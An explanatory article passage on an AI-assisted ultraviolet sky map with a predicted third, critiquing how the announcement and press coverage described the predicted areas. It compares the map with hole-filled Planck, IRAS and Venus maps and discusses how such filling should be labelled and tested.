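Choosing a comparison map that the model did not use may not solve the problem. Planck, a European satellite that observed the sky in microwaves, mapped the glow of cold dust at 353 gigahertz. This map shows much of the same dust as the infrared maps, so even if Claude's agents never used it, it would match the predicted ultraviolet light whether or not it matched the real light. Tests of how ultraviolet light relates to dust are safest when they use only measured pixels.

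### How the announcement and the press described the predicted third

Ménard states clearly, directly below the picture, that a third of the map is predicted. But many people will first see the announcement as a link preview, which websites and messaging apps usually build from a title, a one-line summary and an image. Anthropic calls the work the first complete map of the sky in ultraviolet light in its preview title and summary and in the image description, without mentioning prediction in any of them.

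赛博禅心 mentions the predicted third of the map in bold in its second paragraph, along with the labels and error estimates. It prints the finished picture twice, but the caption calls it simply an all-sky ultraviolet map. The article later describes the glowing clouds and dust rings visible in the picture without saying whether a telescope observed them.

IT之家's headline credits Claude Science with helping to draw about a third of the map. This is misleading because Claude's agents processed the whole map, including the measured part, and because readers can't tell from "draw" that the values in that third are estimates. The article is much clearer, explaining that not every pixel comes from an ultraviolet measurement and that the estimated areas include large parts of the Galactic plane. But it contradicts this by defining the complete map as ultraviolet observations of the entire sky joined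 into one picture.

About three hours later, the Chinese site DoNews published a near-copy of IT之家's report under the same headline. It repeated the definition but gave a better one-line summary, explaining that a model estimated about a third of the area from data at several wavelengths and that the rest is measured.

The German website has the plainest wording. Schock begins the page's summary by saying that a third of the map is calculated, not measured. Schock adds that the 10 percent error applies only to the test areas, not to the unobserved sky, and reports finding no independent check of the map one day after its release. The article discloses that AI tools helped produce it too. Its main illustration is a labelled AI-generated image instead of the map.

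All of these reports state in the text what fraction of the map is predicted, but they mostly omit where the predicted pixels are. A reader who knows that a third of the map is predicted still can't tell whether a particular cloud in Orion is real data. Only the label layer shows this, and it is on a different page from the picture that people copy.

Putting the labels in the picture itself would be more robust. Ménard could publish a second version with the predicted areas slightly greyed out or thinly outlined. This version would be less attractive, and the narrow slivers between GALEX images would be too small to outline, but the large gaps would stay marked when people reposted the picture.

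### Other maps with filled-in areas

Astronomers have filled holes in sky maps for decades, and they usually distribute the labels with the data. CADE, a French archive of sky maps, offers the infrared maps from the IRAS satellite in two versions. In one version, data from DIRBE, an instrument on a later satellite, fill the regions that IRAS did not observe. The files for this version have "NOHOLES" in their names, so users can see that the holes have been filled before they open a file. DIRBE recorded much less detail than IRAS, but its values are measurements, so they can serve as evidence about the infrared brightness of those regions.

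Each Planck map file contains the measured brightness, the number of observations of each pixel (the hit count), and a map of the noise, according to ESA's *Frequency maps in Temperature and Polarization*. Users can also download masks that mark which pixels to leave out for the Galactic plane and for bright individual sources. Because the hit counts and noise are in the same file as the brightness, anyone who copies the file copies them too. A hit count also gives more information than a yes-or-no label, since it distinguishes a pixel observed once from one observed a thousand times.

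The Planck satellite scanned the whole sky to map the cosmic microwave background, the faint light left over from the early universe. Near the Galactic plane, microwaves from the Milky Way outshine this background. Planck's scientists combined several frequencies to separate the two, and where this failed, they filled in the map. In one of the maps released in 2013, the filled area was about 3 percent of the sky, and the release included a mask marking those pixels.

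The filling method differs from Ménard's in an important way. It was a constrained Gaussian realization, which means a random pattern that fits the measurements around the hole and has the same statistical properties as the rest of the background. Suppose that the background typically varies by 100 microkelvins (millionths of a degree) and that a hidden point has a correlation of 0.6 with a measured neighbour. If the neighbour is 100 microkelvins above average, the best guess for the hidden point is 60, with an uncertainty of

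*100 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 80 microkelvins*

The method draws a random value from that range instead of using 60, so one version of the map might have 120 at this point and another might have 10.

Such a value is useless as a prediction for one point, but the filled area has a realistic texture. A map filled with best guesses would be too smooth. The ultraviolet map also has this problem if its model predicts best guesses, as most such models do. With a correlation of 0.82 between infrared and far-ultraviolet light, straight-line predictions have only about two-thirds of the variance of the real light. An astronomer who compared the texture of dust clouds in measured and predicted areas could mistake this smoothness for a property of the Galactic plane.

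The two kinds of filling also need different tests. A random pattern would score worse than a smooth guess if compared with the truth pixel by pixel, so the sensible test is whether its statistics are right. Scientists can check this on simulated skies, which Planck's teams also used to test their methods for separating the background from the Galaxy. Users of the ultraviolet map want to know how bright a particular cloud is, so Ménard's comparison with hidden measurements is the more relevant test for that map.

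Other researchers have since filled holes in Planck's maps. The *data products* page of the Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York, lists filled versions at 353, 545 and 857 gigahertz, each with "inpainted" after its name. Anyone comparing one of these with Ménard's map would have to exclude pixels filled in either map, because otherwise part of the comparison could be between two sets of predictions.

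Anthropic had published a partly predicted map of its own a month before the ultraviolet one. It released two AI models in September 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) presents their research abilities as an early glimpse of how AI will contribute to science. One example was an elevation map of a third of Venus, made by training on a map of a fifth of the planet. The summary of Boero's *Anthropic dévoile Claude Fable 5.1 et Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) also leaves out the prediction, stating only that the models were used to map Venus.

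The training map probably came from radar images that NASA's Magellan spacecraft took in the early 1990s. Magellan imaged most of the surface, but detailed heights require two images of the same ground from different angles, and those exist for only about a fifth of the surface. It is unclear whether the one-third coverage figure includes the training area. If it does, the model added heights for about 13 percent of the planet rather than a full third.

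Neither figure shows how accurate the heights are. Hiding parts of the training map and predicting them would measure the error only on familiar terrain, which is also the weakness of the ultraviolet test. But Magellan's altimeter also measured heights over nearly the whole planet, in patches roughly 10 kilometres or more across. Averaging the predicted heights over each patch and comparing them with the altimeter's would test the model far from its training area, as long as the model did not use the altimeter data as an input. This test could reveal a plateau predicted 500 metres too high, but not a misplaced ridge inside a patch.

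Geologists using the Venus map would need the same kind of label as users of the ultraviolet map. If the model estimated heights from radar brightness, a geologist who compared predicted slopes with radar brightness would partly recover the rule the model had learned.
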